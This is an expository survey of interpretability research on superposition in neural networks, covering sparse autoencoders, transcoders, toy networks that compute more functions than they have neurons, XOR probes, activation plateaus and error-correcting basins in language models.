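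Missing citations do not rule out influence. Gao and colleagues thank Jake Mendel and Lawrence Chan, who wrote the August paper with two others, for valuable discussions. But they explain in some detail why they chose TopK, and computation in superposition is not one of their reasons.

### Features on a handful of neurons

Three neurons were enough to identify the phrase "social security" in a Pythia model. Hänni and colleagues expected such cases to be uncommon in networks that use superposition heavily, because their constructions spread each feature across many more neurons. In the earlier example of universal AND with 10,000 neurons, each feature connects to about 1,000.

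Later theory made this expectation less certain. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons used for each output grows only logarithmically with the number of outputs, and the construction fits more features than spreading each output across more neurons does. The work on packing small networks also supported using few neurons per task.

The question mattered little in practice to most SAE builders. The GPT-4 dictionary and the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries decompose the residual stream, which has no neurons. Even on an MLP layer, SAE training favors neither directions that involve few neurons nor those that involve many.

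### Features the model never uses

The warning about unused features came from the result that a random layer already makes every pairwise AND readable. An ordinary SAE trains only on the activations, so it does not favour directions that later layers use.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the SAE training objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model and penalised changes in the model's final predictions. Reconstructing parts of the activations that later layers don't use therefore doesn't reduce the training loss. These end-to-end SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs, with fewer latents.

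A reconstruction could lead to the right predictions through different computations than the original activations do, so Braun and colleagues also tested a version that had to reproduce the activations of later layers.

Transcoders deal with a different part of the problem. A transcoder receives the input x of an MLP layer and learns to imitate the layer's output y:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

y′ = b₀ + c₁g₁ + … + cₘgₘ.

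Training minimises |y − y′|² plus the usual sparsity penalty. Each latent thus represents a small piece of computation that reads from direction eᵢ (row i of E) and writes to direction gᵢ. If latent i in one layer writes to the residual stream and latent j in a later layer reads from it, their direct connection has strength eⱼ · gᵢ on every input, and only the activity of latent i varies. With an SAE on each side of an MLP layer, the connection between two latents passes through the layer's neurons and can change from one input to the next.

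*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, which had been an obstacle to circuit tracing. A transcoder latent describes something the layer does, but later layers may ignore that part of the output. A transcoder trained on a layer with random weights, for example, could accurately describe a computation that serves no purpose.

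End-to-end SAEs appeared in May 2024 and transcoders in June, both before the warning, so neither seems to have been a response to it. Braun and colleagues worried that SAEs might learn the structure of the data instead of that of the network's computation. This is close to Hänni and colleagues' concern, and both projects had members at Apollo Research. But Bricken and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2023, so the January theory need not have been the source.

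Shi and colleagues distinguish between finding a feature in the activations and explaining its role. For the second, stronger claim, they require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by removing latents one at a time. The effects were concentrated on the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing single dimensions of the residual stream. The latents therefore had fairly specific effects on average, but we can't tell from this average how many of them the model needs.

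### Better encoders from compressed sensing

Older mathematics influenced dictionary work more clearly than the new theorems did. For example, researchers can keep an SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with a slower, more accurate method from sparse coding.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects dictionary entries one at a time and adjusts their coefficients as it goes. Gradient pursuit reconstructed activations better than the encoders did, though the gap was smaller for Gated SAEs. Dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents usually beat those trained with about 10, even when gradient pursuit could use only 10. This suggests that a sparsity setting that suits the encoder may not produce the best dictionary.

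In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024), O'Neill and colleagues used the term "amortisation gap" for the accuracy lost by using a one-step encoder.

A short argument shows why the gap cannot be zero when features outnumber dimensions. Suppose any two features can be active together, with any positive values. Latent i should then return fᵢ exactly, whatever the value of fⱼ. If its encoder weights are eᵢ, this requires

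eᵢ · wᵢ = 1 and eᵢ · wⱼ = 0 for every j ≠ i.

The table of read-offs against directions would then need rank F, but its rank is at most d, as in the earlier bound on linear read-offs. So when F is larger than d, no choice of weights works, even with a ReLU or a threshold.

A better algorithm can recover the active features in cases where even the best one-step encoder must make mistakes. One such case has 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active. Any 6 of the directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so only one set of at most 3 features fits the activations, and checking all 560 possible sets of three would find it. O'Neill and colleagues found that more expressive encoders recovered the active features more accurately with little extra compute, and that they also produced more interpretable latents on language model activations.

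*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) makes compressed sensing one of three steps for extracting features from a network. Compressed sensing guarantees that sparse coding can separate features once the network has represented them as a linear mixture. By the argument above, this guarantee does not extend to an ordinary SAE's encoder, even if the SAE has learned the right dictionary.

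Matching-pursuit SAEs build a stronger method into training. The encoder finds the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. With the three directions used earlier,

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.6, 0.8),

suppose only the third feature is active, with value 1. The three matches are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The encoder selects the third entry, nothing remains after the subtraction, and it stops. A ReLU encoder that read along the same directions, with no constants, would report all three features as active.

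Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced this design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) to capture features that depend on one another, such as a general category and its members. They argued that a single linear read-off cannot recover some useful features. They took the algorithm from sparse coding, and so deliberately departed from the argument for a weak encoder.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives some support to that argument. On its synthetic data, matching-pursuit SAEs used the interference between features to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. So a more powerful encoder solves the recovery problem better when the dictionary is correct, but it can also produce good reconstructions from a wrong dictionary.

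### A change of priorities

Dictionary learning has become less central to interpretability research. In March 2025, members of the Google DeepMind team behind Gated and JumpReLU SAEs reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than SAE-based probes did. They gave SAE research lower priority, though the company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, which includes both SAEs and transcoders.

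Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes a broader shift by Anthropic's interpretability team, from trying to fully explain neural networks towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these methods in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

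## Do small trained networks compute in superposition? Tests of 2025 and 2026

The theorems on universal AND and deep circuits prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Before 2025, the main trained example was the 2022 experiment on absolute values. Researchers have since trained several small networks on tasks closer to the theory and examined their learned weights.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred ReLUs

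In January 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues tested their first parameter decomposition method on a network with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse features. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. The network had to output x + ReLU(x) for every feature x.

A fixed random matrix W_E assigned each feature a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from this stream and added their results to it, and the transpose of W_E then mapped the stream to the outputs. The stream carried x past the neurons, so they only had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

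Without superposition, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. Each ignored feature causes an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 features roughly equally, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the residual stream. They first posted the result in June 2025, and their group included Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped to design the network. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so reading x back from the stream also picks up a little of every other active feature. The result is x − Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E and I is the identity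 matrix. To correct this error, the neurons have to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a single layer of neurons directly on this target and got the same results as before. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual stream only made training easier. If so, a network trained with the mixing term should keep its advantage after the term is removed. Bhagat and colleagues removed it and continued training, and the loss immediately returned to the baseline.

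It may seem odd that a harder target leads to a lower loss. A rough calculation explains it. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time and that the neurons' input weights are never negative, which is nearly true of the trained network. A negative input then switches every neuron off. A positive one passes through the neurons as if through a single matrix A, whose rank is at most 50. The average loss per feature is

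(|I + M − A|² + |M|²)/600,

where |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If M = 0, the best A still leaves 50 of the identity matrix's 100, which gives 50/600, the baseline. With mixing, A can cover the 50 directions in which I + M is largest. In the other directions M is mostly negative and cancels part of I, so leaving them out costs less. For a symmetric random M the formula is lowest when the entries are about 0.028, and the loss is then about 0.063. Both numbers are close to the measured ones.

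The calculation also fits the finding that the neurons mostly use the top 50 directions of I + M. But Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained weights. Weights they built from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

### Penalising large errors

Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the theory of packing small networks into a large one, suggested changing the loss. The main aim in that theory is to limit the worst errors, and many small ones are acceptable. Squared error doesn't reflect this aim very well.

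Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed this suggestion in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026). They removed the residual stream, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so a typical input had two active features.

The network computed half of the 100 features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly even results, which varied little over ten random starts.

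The learned input weights fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and two codewords share about 0.6 neurons on average. The output weights read each feature mainly from the neurons in its own codeword.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that the codewords identify the features by moving the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the largest output always switched to the other feature.

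They then rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers, one for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and one to scale the read-offs. The read-offs came from the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which undoes a linear map as well as possible. The table compares the fourth-power loss of several networks with that of the trained one.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
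|---|---|
| Three numbers, learned codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, a constant added for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

Designed codewords do as well as learned ones, so it hardly matters which neurons a feature gets as long as the overlaps are small. This agrees with *Circuits in Superposition 2*, where carefully arranging the neurons also limits overlaps. The remaining 13% comes from differences between individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand.

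This is good evidence that a trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. But the outputs are not very accurate. When a single feature is active, the network returns only about 0.81 of the correct value, because shrinking all the outputs also shrinks the interference. As in the experiment on absolute values, the network also never has to combine features.

### Why the exponent matters

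An example with three features in two dimensions shows the difference. Assume exactly one feature is active, with value 1, and the read-offs are linear. If the network gives two features perpendicular directions and drops the third, it makes an error of 1 on a third of the inputs and no error on the others. If it spreads the three directions evenly around a circle, the best read-offs return 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two, so every input has three errors of size 1/3.

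| Arrangement | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three directions around a circle | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 3 × 1/81 = 1/27 |

The two arrangements tie on squared error, but sharing does much better on fourth-power error. The forum post *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition* makes the same squared-error comparison and suggests that, with one active feature, all arrangements that use every dimension tie. Least squares confirms this, because the best linear read-offs turn any such arrangement of F features in d dimensions into a projection, with an average squared error of 1 − d/F.

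A tie doesn't rule out superposition, but any other pressure in the experiment can then determine whether the network uses it. In the 50-neuron network, one such pressure probably comes from inputs with several active features, where a negative feature can switch off neurons that a positive one needs.

The tie applies only to linear read-offs. The 2022 toy models also used squared error, but the ReLU on their outputs made sharing worthwhile. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* concluded in January 2024 that squared error allows much less superposition than a limit on the largest error does, so the 2026 result matches the earlier theory at least in direction.

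Language models learn to predict the next token with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This loss depends on how far the correct token's score lies above the others. In the circle arrangement, multiplying all the read-offs by 15 gives the correct feature a score of 10 and the other two features scores of −5, so the loss is almost zero. If the network has dropped a feature, all three scores are 0 when that feature is active, and the loss is ln 3, about 1.1.

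In the post's experiments on small linear networks with four different losses, cross-entropy produced superposition most consistently when one feature was active. Squared error was the only loss without a clear pattern in that case. The failure of toy models under squared error is therefore weak evidence against superposition in language models. But this argument covers only a model's final scores, because cross-entropy does not directly measure errors in the middle layers. Their effect on the loss depends on how later layers process them.

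### A learned Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, tested a loss closer to that of language models. The network receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens and must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Training minimises the KL divergence from the correct distribution, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant.

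A Bloom filter is a compact way of storing a set. Each possible item gets a few random positions in a list, and adding an item marks its positions. To look up an item, one checks whether all its positions are marked. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there, because adding other items has marked all its positions.

For example, if there are 200 positions, each token uses 10, and the set contains 10 tokens, then about 40% of the positions are marked. A token outside the set then passes by accident with probability of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in ten thousand. With 400 positions and 20 per token, the probability falls to about one in a hundred million.

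The trained network's weights also fell into two groups, so each token had a sparse set of positions. The input and output weights used exactly the same positions. Where several tokens overlapped, the ReLU layer compressed widely varying incoming values into a narrow range. This resembles the rounding in Hänni and colleagues' error correction layer, although the network has only one such layer.

The network's errors also fit the Bloom filter account. The network usually gave almost all the probability to the correct tokens. In rare cases it gave a nearly equal share to an extra token, and all of that token's positions were then marked. The account of the mechanism is incomplete because Gibson could not explain why the probabilities were so even. He also stresses that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in language models.

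### Learning logical ANDs

Newgas trained networks on universal AND itself, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. This is about a fifth of the 4,950 neurons needed to give each pair its own. The loss was based on squared error, but Newgas gave the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs equal total weight, because the many inactive pairs would otherwise dominate the loss.

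The networks computed the ANDs with some error, but they did not use Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction. Every neuron used every input, with a weight that took one of two values. In a typical neuron, about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25.

For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Let A be the average output of neurons with positive weights for both inputs, C the average for those with negative weights for both, and B₁ and B₂ the averages for the two mixed groups. With a constant of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the outputs are:

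| Active inputs | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other active inputs. Newgas's approximate calculation gives an error variance proportional to s²/d for dense weights, against roughly s/√d for the sparse construction, ignoring logarithms. Dense weights are therefore more accurate in wide layers with few active inputs. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The networks stayed dense even when they had enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron.

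The typical error, s/√d, matches Hänni and colleagues' result for random layers. Newgas found that the two-valued weights improve on random ones only by a constant factor. Training therefore produced a solution close to what Hänni and colleagues proved already exists in random, untrained layers.

Adler and Shavit asked in 2024 whether training would produce codes like those in their construction, where both inputs of an AND go to the same set of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for such codes in the signs of trained weights. One of their networks had 16 inputs in eight pairs, 16 neurons, and a single output that should be true if both inputs in at least one pair were active.

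The two inputs in each pair had almost identical weights on the neurons that raised the output. For instance, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on the same six neurons. With enough training data, the researchers could nearly always recover all the pairs from the input weights alone by matching each input to the one with the most similar absolute weights.

This confirms an important part of the construction, but the network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it didn't need to share neurons between ANDs. In a harder test, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on ANDs of four inputs. Training errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. These experiments show that training produces shared codes, but they are weak evidence that trained networks use those codes to compute more ANDs than they have neurons.

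The neurons that lowered the output tended instead to have opposite weights for the two members of a pair, so they responded when only one member was present. A similar mechanism appeared in a 2026 experiment on the names of eight athletes, where a network with six neurons had to tell real names such as "Babe Ruth" from mixtures such as "Peyton Ruth".

A handcrafted solution assigns three neurons to each athlete and four athletes to each neuron. A neuron fires when it receives both a first name and a last name from its list. A real name activates three neurons and a false one activates at most two, so a threshold between two and three separates them.

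The trained network used this method for only a couple of its neurons. Other neurons gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, for example +1 for "Babe", −1 for "Ruth" and +2 for "Peyton". The scores of a real name add up to zero. "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1, and a pair of ReLUs can detect any nonzero total, so two neurons can check any number of names as long as no two people share a first or last name. This requires no superposition, but the total shows only whether a name is real, not whose it is. A task with a single yes-or-no output is therefore a poor test of computation in superposition.

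### Which networks matched the theory?

| Task | Outputs and neurons | What training found | Match with earlier theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUs with a mixing term, squared error | 100 outputs, 50 neurons | Weights fitted to the mixing term | None |
| ReLUs, fourth-power loss | 100 outputs, 50 neurons | Sparse binary codewords | Same type of code as the sparse construction, on a different task |
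| Universal AND | 4,950 outputs, usually 1,000 neurons | Dense weights with two values | Close to the theorem on random layers |
| Eight ANDs joined by OR | 1 output, 16 neurons | Shared codes and neurons with opposite weights | Partly Adler and Shavit's construction |
| Equal probabilities for a few tokens | Many more tokens than dimensions | Sparse binary codes like a Bloom filter | Gibson devised the construction to explain the network |
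| Athletes' names | 1 output, 6 neurons | Two methods, one without superposition | Partly the handcrafted network |

The fourth-power experiment is the best example here of theory guiding practice. The sparse codes had been public for more than two years, Bushnaq changed the loss because the theory focuses on large errors, and the network could have failed to share its neurons. But none of the theorems predicted codewords of five to seven neurons, and none covers ReLUs of continuous inputs. All six networks have only one layer of neurons, so they cannot show whether training would produce error correction between layers.

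## Two predictions tested in language models, 2024 to 2026

The true features of language models are unknown, so researchers have tested the theory indirectly. If it is correct, probes should be able to read combinations of features that are of no use to the model, and later layers should remove small disturbances to the activations.

### XORs of unrelated features

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested in a comment thread that when a linear probe can recover two features from a language model, a probe can often recover their XOR too, even if the model has no obvious reason to compute it. Sam Marks ran experiments to refute this, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (3 January 2024) that Shah was right.

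This is surprising because a weighted sum of two features cannot separate the XOR. As in the earlier argument about AND, the sum's values on (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total as its values on (1, 1) and (0, 0), so no cut-off can separate the two pairs. If the activations contain only f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, a probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. It can get all four right only if an earlier layer has combined the features nonlinearly.

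Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The features were whether a statement began with "Alice:", whether it was negated, and whether it was true. Marks trained linear probes on the residual stream at layer 14, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest. For every XOR Marks tried, a probe had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. One of these XORs was "Alice" XOR "negated", which seems useless for predicting text.

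If such XORs are common, probes should transfer badly to new data. Suppose someone trains a probe for truth on statements that all lack some other feature b. On these statements, truth and truth XOR b are identical, so the probe uses both directions. On statements that have b, truth XOR b is the opposite of truth. If both directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. In practice, probes often transfer reasonably well.

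Weaker XOR directions would resolve the conflict. If the XOR's signal is 30% as strong as truth's, and the probe weights each direction by its strength, the probe's output shrinks by only about a sixth. Marks saw some evidence that XOR directions are weaker. "Negated" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

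Attempts to repeat the result gave less clear evidence. In the replies to Marks's post, one researcher reported over 90% probe accuracy for "Alice" and for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, but at most 75% for their XOR. Another reported that XOR accuracy in the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. A probe that computes OR predicts XOR with 75% accuracy if all four combinations are equally common, so most of these results can be explained without an XOR direction.

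### Did the theory predict the XORs?

The theorem on random layers offers one explanation for why the XOR of two features can be read off even if the model has no use for it. The XOR equals f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂), so if the read-offs of f₁, f₂ and f₁ AND f₂ each have an error below ε, the XOR has an error below 4ε. A cut-off at ½ therefore always gives the correct value when ε is at most ⅛.

Marks had considered a similar explanation and rejected it after repeating the experiments on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. But that control does not really test the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the layer receives both features clearly, and shuffling every layer destroys the computations that produce features such as truth. A better control would keep the trained layers up to some point and randomise only the next one.

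One reply proposed that XORs come from interference. A model might write "Alice" along a slightly different direction when the statement is negated, for example because the features for "Alice" and negation share attention heads. The difference between the two directions then appears only when both features are present, so it encodes their AND. This is consistent with computation in superposition, but it could happen in any network whose features share components. Marks favoured a third explanation, in which a probe adds up many useful features that each correlate weakly with the AND.

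The dates show that the theory explained the finding after the fact. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* came out later in January 2024, cites Marks, and has a section on obtaining XORs from universal AND. The notes behind it were older but private. The argument about random weights followed in a reply to a comment on that post, and the full theorem appeared in August. The experiments confirmed a prediction by Shah that did not come from this theory.

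The finding is also only weak evidence for computation in superposition. The theorem on random layers holds whether or not features outnumber neurons, and a wide layer could make a few XORs readable without superposition. The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so an experiment would need at least 102 features just to have more pairwise XORs than dimensions.

### Why small disturbances should fade

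The prediction about disturbances is more central to the theory. Hänni and colleagues expected that if trained networks contain error correction steps like those in the construction for deep circuits, the networks would also correct small changes to their activations.

Whether a correction step removes a disturbance should depend on the disturbance's direction. Suppose the step sets every read-off below 0.3 to zero, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. A disturbance of length 1 in a random direction changes a typical read-off by 1/√768, or about 0.04, and the step removes this change. A disturbance of the same length along an inactive feature's direction changes that feature's read-off by 1, which is above the threshold, so the step does not remove it.

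A disturbance along a single feature must have a length of at least 0.3 to get through. Halfway between two perpendicular features, the minimum is 0.42, because each feature receives only 71% of the length. In a random direction it is about 2, even with 20,000 features. So there should be a range, called an activation plateau, in which small disturbances have almost no effect. The plateau should be shortest along single features, longer along mixtures of two, and longest along random directions.

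### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested whether plateaus exist and whether they are shorter along feature-like directions. Mendel also co-authored the theory, and the two give the need for error correction as their reason for the experiments. Hänni and colleagues cite the report as a 2023 work, but it dates from July 2024 and mentions an earlier version from March, so it came after the January post that warned errors could compound over several layers.

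Heimersheim rotated the activation vector in the residual stream of GPT-2 small towards a random direction without changing its length, then measured how far the model's predictions moved. The rotation was applied after the first block, at the last of ten tokens. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees when the activations came from real text, but the predictions changed immediately when the activations were artificial, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

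The plateau was shorter when Heimersheim rotated an activation towards one from another text. Two real activations probably differ in a few hundred features, so the direction between them is only a crude substitute for a feature. But it should concentrate the change in fewer features than a random direction does.

Completely random directions had much less effect than random directions with a realistic covariance, so using them as the baseline would have exaggerated the result. Research on SAEs had a similar problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed predictions more than an equally large random change did. Lee and Heimersheim then found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic baselines.

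Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". This objection applies less to the comparison between directions, which starts from real activations in both cases.

### Single features against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether mixtures of two features have longer plateaus than single features. They made the two directions perpendicular and found the sizes x₀ and y₀ at which a disturbance along each one leaves the plateau. For mixtures with components x and y, they then fitted the exponent p in

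(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2 and both directions are equally sensitive, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. If p is larger, an equal mixture of the two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect. If each feature has a fully separate threshold, p is infinite and the mixture has to be 41% larger. A value of p = 2 would also rule out the kind of correction that superposition needs, because the response would then have at most d special directions, which is fewer than the number of features.

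The main experiments disturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in its second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The last column of the table below is calculated from the median exponent.

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
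| SAE latents | The 33 most active latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | A search for directions with large effects on later layers | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
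| Random | Drawn uniformly from all directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The random differences are the strictest control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in that the paired prompts share no concept. The contrastive directions and SAE latents are clearly above this control. The evidence from MELBO is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2 and the method selects for sensitivity.

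The effect is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a single direction, whereas separate thresholds would require it to be 41% larger. The result held in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the researchers changed the layers, the source of the text, the measure of the response or the threshold for leaving the plateau. Across these variations, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

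The effect may be small partly because the directions only approximate the model's features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell from about 2.4 to 2. They also tested a toy network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponents were 3 to 3.4 for its true feature directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The language models' exponents are consistent with a similar mismatch, though the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

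This is better evidence for the theory than the XORs, because the expectation that networks correct errors preceded the experiment, which was designed to test it, and the exponent could have been 2. But an exponent above 2 does not show that the network has more features than dimensions. A network with a separate neuron and threshold for each feature would also produce an exponent above 2, and the experiment used only 33 contrastive directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

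Evidence that a language model filters out interference does not show that it computes in superposition rather than only representing features that way. The 2022 toy models only stored features, yet they used negative constants and ReLUs to remove interference. A language model that stores overlapping features but computes each new one in its own neuron would also benefit from such filtering. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone does not identify a feature.

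### Other reasons for a plateau

Layer normalisation could also explain the plateaus, because transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them, which could hide changes in length. Both studies therefore rotated activations without changing their length. Later rescaling could still affect the plateaus, but it would not by itself explain why single features are more sensitive than their mixtures. For example, rescaling each coordinate by a fixed amount gives p = 2.

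The measure of the response could also create a flat start, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in any smooth network. The artificial activations in GPT-2 are a partial control, because their curves rose immediately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly used ordinary distance, which does not have this problem. Saturation of the measure would not explain a plateau, because it would flatten the curve at large disturbances rather than small ones. Saturation inside neurons is harder to rule out, and it may be how the correction works, since the flat part of a ReLU removes small errors.

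Redundancy could also make models robust. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that models tolerate changes to whole layers because residual connections let training form many shallow subnetworks that work in parallel. Such redundancy probably explains less about plateaus, because a disturbance early in the residual stream reaches all the later subnetworks at once.

None of these controls rules out robustness learned in training. During training, a model processes only activations from real text, so it may learn to treat nearby activations the same way. Gender and language help predict text, so the model may also learn to respond more to them than to arbitrary mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region where real ones lie, without correcting each feature separately.

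### Basins around natural activations

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues found error-correcting basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*). They measured how strongly a few layers stretch the space around an activation. Natural activations lay in regions that these layers stretched little, so disturbances there grew less than elsewhere. A barrier usually separated two natural activations, where the layers stretched the space more and pushed the two apart. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

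As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths began to change in the same way as those of natural ones, which suggests that the model was moving them towards more natural regions. Similar patterns appeared when the researchers removed the preceding text, which limited what attention could contribute. This points to the MLP layers, which also perform error correction in the theory.

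The basins also matter for the model's output. English, Chinese and Greek text had separate basins, and adding a vector to Llama's activations could make it continue English text in Chinese. On text from a different source than the one used for tuning, adding the vector at the best fixed strength still produced a non-Chinese token 8.2% of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, reduced this to 6.6%.

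Basins could also produce an exponent above 2 without a threshold for each feature. A contrastive direction may lead straight into a neighbouring basin, while a mixture of two such directions may lead towards the border between basins. Disturbing many different activations along the same feature direction could help distinguish the two explanations. If each feature has its own threshold, the disturbance needed for an inactive feature to get through should be roughly the same size for every activation, whereas with basins it should depend on how close the activation is to a border. The exponents published so far can't be used for this test, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the median over their 30 starting activations before fitting the exponents.

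## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are in superposition

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October and November 2026, several of them re-examined such neurons with newer tools and concluded that most have clearer meanings than people had thought. If they are right, the theory loses its original motivation, but features could still outnumber dimensions, and layers could still compute more features than they have neurons.

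### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 study that discussed the cat-and-car neuron, but now rejects its interpretation of the neuron. He thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same article reports sharp criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

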